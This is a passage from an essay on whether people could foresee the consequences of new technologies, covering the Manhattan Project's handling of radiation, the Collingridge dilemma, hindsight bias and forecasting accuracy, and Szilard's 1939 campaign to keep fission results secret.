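Wellerstein's more recent work makes this reply less convincing, at least for Truman. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, he argues that the president probably believed Hiroshima was a military base and did not learn it was a city until 8 August, two days after the attack. The misunderstanding seems to have come from another bad handover. Ross reviews the book behind this argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*. He writes that Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto, the old capital, and exaggerated the contrast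 between it and Hiroshima. Truman took this as a choice between a city and a military target. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one".

If this is right, Truman did not think he was ordering a massacre, so we can't assume that he would have been indifferent to some extra deaths. The day after the Nagasaki attack, he ordered the atomic bombing to stop and told his cabinet that he was horrified at killing "all those kids". This is some evidence that better information could have changed his decisions. However, it also suggests that radiation was the wrong thing to brief him on. If he thought the victims would be soldiers, he might have accepted radiation sickness as one more way for soldiers to die. Telling him plainly that Hiroshima was full of families would have corrected the larger mistake.

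The argument depends on reading the diary literally and not assuming that Truman had briefings of which no record survives. In a 2026 interview with the American Institute of Physics (*Q&A*), Wellerstein says historians have tended to fill such gaps with whatever makes sense in retrospect. He adds that people often half-know things, so the question of whether someone knew may not have a yes-or-no answer.

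### Knowing and caring

Compartmentalisation explains fairly well why the physicists and the doctors never combined what they knew, but it doesn't explain Groves, who made the rules and could read anything in the project. Malloy suggests that he suffered from "self-compartmentalization", meaning that he ignored or delegated whatever did not bear directly on producing and using the bomb. Wellerstein likes the idea and thinks, more generally, that the information wasn't passed up because knowing something and thinking it important are linked. Oppenheimer didn't care much about radiation, so Groves didn't, and so Stimson and Truman never heard of it in any useful form.

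Narrowed attention is therefore a cause here too, because each person in a chain chooses what to pass on by what seems to matter for the goal. Groves and Oppenheimer considered radiation when it threatened air crews, or ranchers who might sue, but not when it threatened people in Japan, who were the enemy and had no way to complain. It is hard to blame this on a missing channel, because the same men knew about both the radiation and the planned bombing.

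The journalist Fred Kaplan (2023) judges Groves more harshly in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*. He argues that Groves went from ignorance to denial and then to deliberate deception, because he feared the public would reject nuclear weapons if they seemed like poison gas. In late November 1945, Warren reported to Groves that about 1,300 of some 4,000 hospital patients in the two cities had shown effects of radiation, and that roughly half of those had died. Three days later, Groves told a Senate committee that it would take an accident for radiation to kill the average person within range, and that doctors called such a death "a very pleasant way to die".

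Wellerstein calls Groves's public statements spin and not a cover-up. That seems fair for August, when the newspapers really were full of false reports from Japan, but rather generous for November, when Groves had Warren's figures. Deception is a weaker explanation for the July memo to Marshall. Groves had little to gain by misleading his own superior about the safety of American soldiers, and a great deal to lose if they fell ill. (They might have been fine, since Wellerstein notes that a bomb exploded high in the air can leave little contamination. But Groves had simply cut the warnings, without working out whether they applied.)

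A better reporting line might have got Warren's memo to Marshall intact. But Marshall would still have had to decide how much it mattered while he was planning an invasion and had many other papers to read.

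## Two views that deny a failure of foresight

A community that misses a consequence through narrow attention or lost warnings could have done better. The other two explanations blame the community less, because they hold either that people foresaw the consequence but could not act, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Foreseeing without being able to act

The claim that people could not act rests on two premises:

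1. Someone stated the consequence clearly while a different decision was still open.
2. The people who believed the statement lacked the power, the law or the allies to change the outcome.

The first premise fails if the statement is vague, late or about a different harm. A memo warning that a new machine will have "grave social effects" does not predict any particular harm, and almost any disaster would fit it.

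The second premise is easier to test once the power to act is divided into parts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on managing environmental and safety risks, divides it into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Someone can have most of these and still be unable to act. Suppose a town's engineers know that a new bypass will flood, and have the skill and staff to drain it, but the drain has to cross the land of a farmer who won't sell. Evidence that the council could have forced a sale and never tried would refute the premise. Evidence that a neighbouring town got its drain built under the same rules would cast serious doubt on it.

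It also matters who was unable to act. Junior engineers can rarely change a project, so if the premise covered only the person who wrote the warning, it would nearly always be true. If the engineer's boss had the power to act but dismissed the warning, the organisation failed. The claim adds something new only when everyone who took the warning seriously lacked the means to act on it. Possible examples are Leo Szilard's failed campaign to keep fission research secret and the American export controls on encryption, which limited how engineers could protect the internet.

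### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, combined the two explanations in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, is that while a technology is still easy to change, people don't know enough about its harm to justify controls, and by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

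His cases included nuclear power, pollution, the car, large irrigation schemes, the space shuttle and tower blocks built from prefabricated parts. Several share features that make mistakes expensive, such as long lead times, large units and a need for specialised infrastructure. A nuclear power station takes years to build and is useless for anything else, so by the time its owners discover it was a mistake, they have spent most of the money.

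Collingridge also described a trap in energy planning that he called the *hedging circle*. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume demand will grow and build extra power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it. Demand then grows as forecast, the planners conclude they were right, and saving energy looks riskier than building another power station.

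The car is a good test of the claim about early ignorance. In July 1908, some twenty years after the first petrol cars, the House of Lords debated the dust cars raised from the roads. According to Hansard (1908), the record of British parliamentary debates, one speaker cited a Royal Commission that had found real damage and discomfort. The commission had suggested changing the design of cars, treating the road surface or regulating speed. So people knew about the dust and had some idea of how to deal with it.

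They worried about more than dust. A newspaper complaint from the same year, which survives in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, also accused motorists of filling the air with "poisonous fumes" and making country lanes unsafe for people on foot. Two of the car's worst effects were therefore in print while cars were still rare, though people had no idea of the scale those effects would reach.

Collingridge could accept this, since he allowed for some early knowledge and claimed only that it is too limited to justify control. But that makes the dilemma harder to test, because people can always disagree about how much knowledge is enough. In *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) add that he is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late".

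*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues from experience that the two halves of the dilemma don't always hold together, since if they did, nobody could ever control a technology. Few technologies were more entrenched than coal, yet estimated deaths from American coal power's air pollution fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, which the article attributes to tighter controls. Ignorance about a new technology's effects is often exaggerated too, because the technology can do harm in a familiar way. If a new industrial process gives off sulphur dioxide, chemists already know what that gas does to lungs.

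Sometimes the ignorance also has an identifiable source. Collingridge studied lead, which people have known to be poisonous since Roman times. Yet in the 1930s a single scientist dominated research on lead in the environment, and Genus and Stirling report that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. It would be odd to say that nobody could have known in this case.

Collingridge thought people could still control technology despite the dilemma. He recommended relying less on prediction and choosing technologies that people can correct later, such as many small power stations instead of a few huge ones.

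### Effects that users create

Early ignorance is more excusable when the harm depends on how people use a technology. Sulphur dioxide behaves the same way whoever releases it, but users and businesses can use a technology in ways that no engineer had in mind.

Andrews describes using a technology as a practice with three parts: the thing itself, the skills and rules for using it, and the meaning people attach to it. A new device disturbs all three. One of his examples is a computer system for entering doctors' orders. It was meant to reduce medical errors, but patient deaths rose significantly after its introduction because it did not perform in real-world conditions as people had anticipated. Reading all of the software's code would probably not have revealed this, since much depended on how busy staff would use it.

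Businesses add effects of their own, such as the supermarket beside the bypass that put the town's shops out of business. This could still count as an immediate consequence, because it required no further breakthrough. Nobody could have named the supermarket chain, which did not yet exist, but the council could have guessed that somebody would want to open a shop where all the cars were going. Anyone who says that an effect was unknowable therefore has to show that people could not have foreseen even its general kind.

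### Hindsight bias

Even a consequence that was hard to predict can look obvious afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome had been. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false.

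Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings had the same effect: students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38%, compared with 21% among those who had been told no result. Across all his events, Fischhoff found that hearing about an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons he made, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

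The news also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

Fischhoff accepted that raising an estimate after the event is not always a mistake. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare. The mistake is believing that one would have known it all along, so he tested that separately. He told 80 other students the outcomes but asked them to answer as if they had not known. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome. The students who knew the outcome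 themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. This casts doubt on claims, when they rest on memory, that someone foresaw a consequence but was unable to act. Victor Weisskopf's recollection that people at Los Alamos constantly discussed radiation sickness may be an example.

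Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 when they repeated the "as if you had not known" experiment with 890 people. A 2025 attempt by Seda and colleagues failed, and they concluded that the original study has low replicability. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have generally found that hindsight bias is real but small to moderate.

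An effect of that size can explain only part of the pattern. Suppose a sensible reader in 1939 would have given some warning a 10% chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 9. If hindsight doubles the odds to 2 to 9, the chance now seems to have been 18%. That could make a reasonable decision look a bit careless, but it would not make the consequence look obvious. The bias may be stronger for famous disasters than for an obscure war in Nepal, and Fischhoff found that less expected outcomes got a bigger boost. Still, if a historian thinks a consequence was 90% likely at the time, hindsight bias is probably not the whole reason.

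Documents from the time partly solve this problem. Once a forecast is written down, neither its author nor a historian can improve it unnoticed. A reply to a warning is even more useful, because it records how the warning looked to someone who didn't know what would happen. But the historian still has to work out which documents to read. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Before the event, it is one paper among thousands, many of which suggest a different outcome.

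### The selection problem

Suppose a field hears 200 warnings over several decades, and 10 come true. A historian studies those 10 disasters and finds that each time, the people in charge ignored a memo that predicted it. The historian concludes that the field ignored good advice. But the people in charge also ignored the other 190 warnings, so they were right to ignore a warning 95% of the time.

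The problem in this story is selection, because people rarely write books about disasters that did not happen. The problem would arise even if everyone's memory were accurate. All ten memos are genuine, and the historian may have read them very carefully.

The same thing happens in arguments about forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few old predictions that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly.

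The warnings about civilian nuclear power mostly did not come true. In the 1970s many people saw it as the leading example of a catastrophic and unmanageable risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the actual harm as "starkly at odds with the cataclysmic expectations". The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The projected death toll from radiation at Fukushima in 2011 is also about zero, though the evacuation killed some ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and estimates put the eventual cancer deaths at around 4,000. Even so, in 2010 American coal power was killing over three times that many people every year. The feared hazards of gene splicing in the 1970s may be another example of warnings that mostly did not come true.

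Neither case proves that the warnings were foolish. Nuclear engineers added several layers of protection because a serious accident would be so destructive, and fear of one helped keep regulators strict. In a real archive, some of the 190 false alarms would probably be warnings that helped prevent what they predicted, though it is often impossible to tell which.

### How accurate old forecasts were

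The figure of 200 warnings is invented, and no one seems to have counted the real warnings in any field. Some researchers have instead scored every forecast in a large set of old technology forecasts, which at least avoids picking only the famous ones.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checks Americans' predictions from that period about inventions and their effects against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and the predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than those of the technology itself. This is probably the best evidence for the view that people could not have known, because it is the pattern one would expect if consequences are harder to know than milestones. But some of the predicted effects did occur, so predicting them was far from hopeless.

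Wise also found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and experts in the particular subject did no better than anyone else. If that holds more widely, it is a little unfair to expect the people closest to a milestone to be the best judges of what will follow. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change, so a person who dismissed every prediction would not have had a better record than the people making them, at least in this collection. This suggests that the 5% success rate in the invented example may be too low, although Wise looked at predictions in general and warnings may be less accurate.

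A later check covers only inventions. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. For computers and communication the figure was about 80%, so the other fields must have done considerably worse on average. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, but it is too crude to say that technology is unpredictable, because some fields were fairly predictable, at least in their milestones.

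Beyond these, the evidence is thin. The online discussion *Futurism's Track Record* includes the same view that progress is easier to predict than its effect on society, but only as an impression. Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to score, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was also usually no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with, so a correct one might have been easy to make. Dan Luu, who scored the predictions of several well-known futurists, found most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to mark right or wrong.

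### When a small chance is worth acting on

Ignoring warnings can be a terrible policy even if it is right 95% of the time. Suppose each disaster destroys 100 units of resources, and acting on a warning takes 1 unit and prevents the disaster if one was coming. A field that ignores 200 warnings suffers 10 disasters and loses 1,000 units, while a field that acts on all 200 uses only 200 units, even though 190 of them go to false alarms.

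If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, preventing it is worthwhile whenever the damage would be more than 20 times the cost of prevention. This is roughly why nuclear plants and airliners have backup systems that are almost never used. Their designers don't need to believe that a particular failure is likely.

But the result depends heavily on what acting on a warning involves. If it means giving up the milestone, the loss might be 50 units instead of 1. Acting on all 200 warnings would then lose 10,000 units to prevent 1,000 units of damage, and ignoring them would be sensible. A field may also be able to investigate warnings before deciding whether to act. If investigating a warning uses a tenth of a unit and exposes half of the false alarms, then checking all 200 uses 20 units and leaves 105 to act on. With precautions at 1 unit each, the total is 125 units, compared with 200 for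 acting on everything. A field that looked into a warning and set it aside for good reasons has therefore behaved differently from one that never looked, even if the same disaster followed.

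## Nuclear fission: whether physicists saw the bomb coming, 1903–1940

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, examined letters, notebooks and newspapers from 1939 and the decades before it. They found that scientists had speculated about atomic explosives for over thirty years, contrary to the familiar story that physicists split the atom out of curiosity and thought about weapons only afterwards. They also found that by the end of 1939 anyone who followed science could have known that a bomb was conceivable, but few people discussed what such a weapon would mean or whether they ought to build it.

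*Fission* is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, the core of an atom, into two large pieces. The milestone here is a chain reaction, in which each fission sets off others, and the immediate consequence is the atomic bomb. A team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States exploded the first bomb less than three years later, in July 1945.

### Warnings without a mechanism

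Radioactivity showed that atoms contain enormous energy, and people saw early on that this could be dangerous. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that the earth was a "storehouse stuffed with explosives" that was possibly only waiting for a detonator. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that atomic energy would certainly come, though it might take a century, and that scientists must consider themselves responsible for the results of their discoveries.

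Others dismissed the worry. The British physicist Francis Aston compared people who wanted to suppress such research to apelike ancestors objecting to cooked food. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, made the most famous dismissal of atomic energy in September 1933. He said that anyone who thought we could use it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. People tend to forget that condition, but on the evidence he had, he was right. His laboratory had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. With protons of 1 MeV each, the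 experimenters put in 100 million MeV for every 17 MeV released, or nearly six million times as much.

Rutherford also hedged in private, telling Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, around 1930 that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that neutrons, which his colleague James Chadwick had identified in 1932, opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce slow ones with little energy.

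The early warnings described the right kind of danger, but nobody could do much in response. Soddy's detonator was imaginary, so there was no particular experiment to stop or keep secret. The only obvious precaution was to stop studying atoms altogether. The bishop of Ripon, half joking, suggested something like this in 1927 when he proposed a ten-year holiday for physics and chemistry.

### Why fission surprised everyone

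Every nuclear reaction recognised before December 1938 knocked a small piece off a nucleus or, at most, split a very light one. So when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and found new kinds of radioactivity, the group seemed to have made elements slightly heavier than uranium. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years trying to identify as many as sixteen products.

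Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, thought that one of these substances was radium. Chemists usually isolated radium by adding barium, which is chemically similar, and then separating the two. This time the radioactive substance stayed with the barium, and they had to conclude that it was barium, whose nucleus is a little over half as heavy as uranium's. They said this contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics, and acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

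Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, worked out the explanation over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch. A uranium nucleus behaves a bit like a drop of liquid. A neutron can make it wobble and stretch, and then the electrical repulsion between its two ends tears it apart. They calculated that each fission would release about 200 MeV, whereas even a violent chemical reaction releases only a few electronvolts per molecule.

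"Oh, what fools we have been!" said the Danish physicist Niels Bohr when Frisch told him about fission. Badash and colleagues point out that the known masses of nuclei were accurate enough to show that splitting a heavy one would release energy, and they find no sign that anyone had suggested it. The German chemist Ida Noddack did suggest in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large fragments, but few people took her seriously. Still, Bohr's verdict seems a little harsh, because knowing that a split would release energy is different from knowing that it can happen, just as knowing that a boulder would release energy by rolling down a hill doesn't tell you that a pebble could dislodge it.

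### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A single fission is far too small to notice without instruments. It matters only if it causes more fissions, which it could do by releasing neutrons. Suppose that, on average, *k* of the neutrons from each fission split another nucleus. One fission then leads to *k* fissions in the next step, *k*² in the step after, and *k*ⁿ in the *n*th step.

If *k* is 0.9, the reaction dies out, because 0.9⁸⁰ is about 0.0002. If *k* is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor. If *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and 80 doublings give

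2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions.

That many atoms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, weigh about half a kilogram. Splitting them releases as much energy as roughly 9,000 tons of TNT. Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that each step would take 2.6 billionths of a second, so all 80 would take about 0.2 microseconds. Their estimate was too short, but steps four times as long would still total less than a microsecond. Nearly all the energy comes from the last few doublings, so a bomb has to hold together almost to the end.

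The number of neutrons that a fission releases is larger than *k*, because some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed without causing another fission. If each fission released only one neutron, any loss would bring *k* below 1, and no design could work. Each fission actually releases about 2.5, so a chain reaction can lose up to 1.5 neutrons per fission and keep going. In January 1939 nobody knew this number, and whether fission could be used in a weapon depended on it.

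### Open talk of bombs in 1939

Physicists very quickly saw that fission could mean atomic energy and bombs. On 25 January 1939 John Dunning, at Columbia University in New York, detected fission and wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Two days later he recorded that his group had agreed to keep quiet because of the international implications, but Bohr and Fermi had announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the day before. In California, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. According to his colleague Luis Alvarez, after seeing the evidence he was soon talking about bombs. In February he wrote to a friend that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might "blow itself to hell".

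The public heard about it too. *Science News Letter* connected fission with explosives on 11 February, apparently for the first time in print. When the American Physical Society met in Washington in April, newspapers reported a debate over whether experiments might blow up two miles of the landscape. William Laurence of the New York Times wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would make a hole 100 miles across. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation showing that a large enough mass of uranium could release its energy in an extremely violent explosion.

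Scientists talked much less about whether to build such a weapon. Badash and colleagues found no record of a moral objection at the April meeting. The Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard called fission a "diabolical discovery", and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote that he didn't trust people with a weapon of such power. But Snow also wrote that there was "no ethical problem", because every large laboratory would find the same results and America had to get the weapon before Germany did. Several scientists later refused to work on the bomb, but none of the refusals that Badash and colleagues collected dates from 1939.

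Several reasons have been given for why physicists did not do more to address the consequences of fission. Most thought a bomb was so far off that the next generation would have to deal with it. They were also afraid of Germany. Their training taught them to stay close to the data, and their professional societies didn't take positions on public questions. There was also no precedent for holding a scientist responsible for what others did with basic research.

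The first reason has the best support in documents from the time, but it conflicts somewhat with the second, because physicists who thought a bomb too remote to consider had little reason to fear a German one. Badash and colleagues reconcile the two by arguing that physicists didn't expect a bomb to work but felt they had to prove that it couldn't. This is plausible, and it would explain why nobody planned for success. I find the appeal to scientific temperament less convincing, because they describe scientists as mostly unspeculative after many pages on eminent scientists who speculated about atomic energy for decades.

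### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin in 1933 after Hitler came to power, took the danger most seriously. Rutherford's moonshine remark annoyed him, and while walking in London that autumn he realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He began applying for patents on the idea in 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

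*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what Szilard did next from letters, telegrams and interviews. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He expected people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, disliked secrecy, and suspected that he wanted the patents for money.

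They had good reason to doubt him. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian points out that Szilard's patent depended on a nuclear reaction nobody knew to exist. The elements he favoured, such as beryllium and indium, did not work. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks the patent was mainly a way to get British officials interested. Szilard eventually gave up too, and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent, just as Hahn and Strassmann were puzzling over their barium. He cabled five weeks later to cancel the withdrawal.

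By then Szilard was in New York, and he wanted physicists to keep secret from Germany any discovery that fission releases neutrons. He asked Isidor Rabi, a professor at Columbia, to put this to Fermi, who had recently moved there from Italy. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

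Szilard told this story many years later, so he may have the exact words wrong, but Fermi's actions fit it. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in Paris, that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He said he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, but didn't mention secrecy.

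No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In *Nature* on 18 March, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi, who had just reluctantly gone along with the majority in delaying their papers, now argued that there was no secret left. Szilard answered that the important number, how many neutrons each fission released, was still unpublished.

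On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record who had been first but not print the papers. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help. Bohr agreed to the plan, although he doubted that anyone could build a bomb or keep the secret. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards Joliot cabled that he would publish.

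Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account from 1945, attributes the French refusal to stop publishing to a single American paper that had appeared before everyone joined the agreement. This was part of the reason, because a news agency had wrongly reported that the French had merely confirmed an American result, which suggested that the Americans were already publishing. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought that nuclear power would arrive long before any bomb. They needed to publish first to get money for that work. They didn't believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also expected private copies of papers to reach Germany anyway.

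The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive, and on 29 April German officials met and decided to secure the country's uranium. The paper prompted official interest in Britain the same week.

Columbia gave up on secrecy as well, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the neutron results, and concluded that they had already leaked. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

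### Publish or withhold

We can model the choice between publishing and delaying as a game between two laboratories, Columbia and Paris. A laboratory earns 4 points of credit for publishing alone, 2 for publishing at the same time as the other, and 1 for delaying by agreement. If either laboratory publishes, both lose *D* points because publication helps Germany. Each cell below lists Columbia's total first. The numbers are invented, but their order follows the concerns the physicists expressed.

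| | Paris withholds | Paris publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Columbia withholds** | 1, 1 | −*D*, 4 − *D* |
| **Columbia publishes** | 4 − *D*, −*D* | 2 − *D*, 2 − *D* |

If Paris publishes, Columbia always does better by publishing too, because the secret is already out and publishing earns it some credit. If Paris withholds, Columbia should withhold only when 1 is more than 4 − *D*, that is, when *D* is more than 3.

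Suppose first that *D* is 2. Each laboratory then does better by publishing, whatever the other does, so both publish and get 0 points each. They would have had 1 each if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a polite request by telegram won't solve it.

Suppose that *D* is 5. Each laboratory would like to withhold, but only if the other does. Columbia should withhold if it thinks the chance *p* that Paris will withhold is at least 2/(*D* − 1), which here is one half. As the danger grows, Columbia needs less trust in Paris. If *D* were 11, a 20% chance would be enough.

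*D* measures only the extra danger from publishing, so someone could be very frightened of a German bomb and still think *D* was tiny if they expected the Germans to work out the physics for themselves. Joliot's team had doubts of this kind about secrecy, and they also doubted that others would keep the agreement. Either doubt could have been enough to make them publish, so we can't tell from their decision which mattered more.

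Szilard argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because "we would know his results and he would not know our results". In the table, this adds a bonus for a laboratory that withholds while the other publishes. The bonus would have to be worth more than 2 points to make up for the lost credit. It may have been worth that much to Szilard, who had no job and thought war was coming. Fermi disagreed, and a group that depended on its publications for funding probably would have too.

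Secrecy worked much better in 1940, when several of these numbers had changed. Europe was at war, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier. The government left secrecy to the scientists, and Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Authors lost less credit by waiting, because their papers kept the original dates and Breit expected to publish them eventually with an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish. A laboratory that wanted to publish anyway would have had trouble finding an American journal to print its work.

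One of the papers they withheld reported Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which was few enough for carbon to be useful in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed after George Pegram, the head of the physics department, asked him too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption inaccurately, decided that carbon was unsuitable, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, but the episode suggests that withholding a result could matter even after the basic idea was public.

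The system did not stop the *Physical Review* from printing a letter in June 1940 in which two Berkeley physicists reported a new element, neptunium. They hadn't noticed that it was the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb.

### How much uranium-235

Many physicists still had good reason to think a bomb impractical. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosion. Bohr had argued that slow neutrons split only the other 0.7%, uranium-235, and in April 1939 he said that separating enough of it "would take the entire efforts of a country". But he and most of the others seem not to have calculated how much a bomb would need. At the Washington meeting, Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke of a mass a yard across, which would weigh over seven tonnes.

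Early in 1940 Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a colleague at Birmingham, what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. To find the *critical mass*, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, they used a formula that Peierls had published the year before without putting numbers into it (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). In a small lump, most neutrons reach the surface and escape. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a larger share of the neutrons hit nuclei before they can escape.

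They assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a nucleus would cause fission. From the density of the metal and the target area of each nucleus, they calculated that a neutron would travel an average of 2.6 centimetres before a collision. Peierls's formula then gave a critical radius of 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams. In their memorandum to the British government, the same one that warned about radiation, they wrote that apparently nobody had seriously considered pure uranium-235 before.

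The critical mass of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) traces the mistake to the target area they assumed each nucleus presents to a neutron. They used 10 barns, and the modern figure is about 1.2. Correcting that figure alone raises their result to around 350 kilograms, so other errors must have pushed their estimate up. One, as *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) points out, was ignoring scattering, in which neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them and so stay in the metal longer.

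Historians of physics disagree about how excusable this error was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* describes the 10-barn cross-section as an invention, twenty times the value known in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that it was a reasonable guess at the time. An American measurement from 1939 implied a much smaller figure, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known about it. James Chadwick, who did know about it, sat on the government committee that examined the memorandum. He realised that its estimate of the critical mass was too low and had Frisch help him measure the cross-section properly.

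But the mistake did not ruin the argument. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could make 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. It would make 600 grams in six days and 46 kilograms in about fifteen months, so a bomb would still have been possible during the war if the tubes had worked as they hoped. They also said that the critical size was the one uncertain part, and suggested experiments to check it. Reed (2024), in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, calls their analysis "fundamentally sound", which seems fair.

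Even an expert could be vague about how much uranium-235 a bomb needed without doing this calculation carefully. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), when the German physicist Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he couldn't believe that the Americans had obtained the two tons he thought they would need. Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms.

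### The four questions

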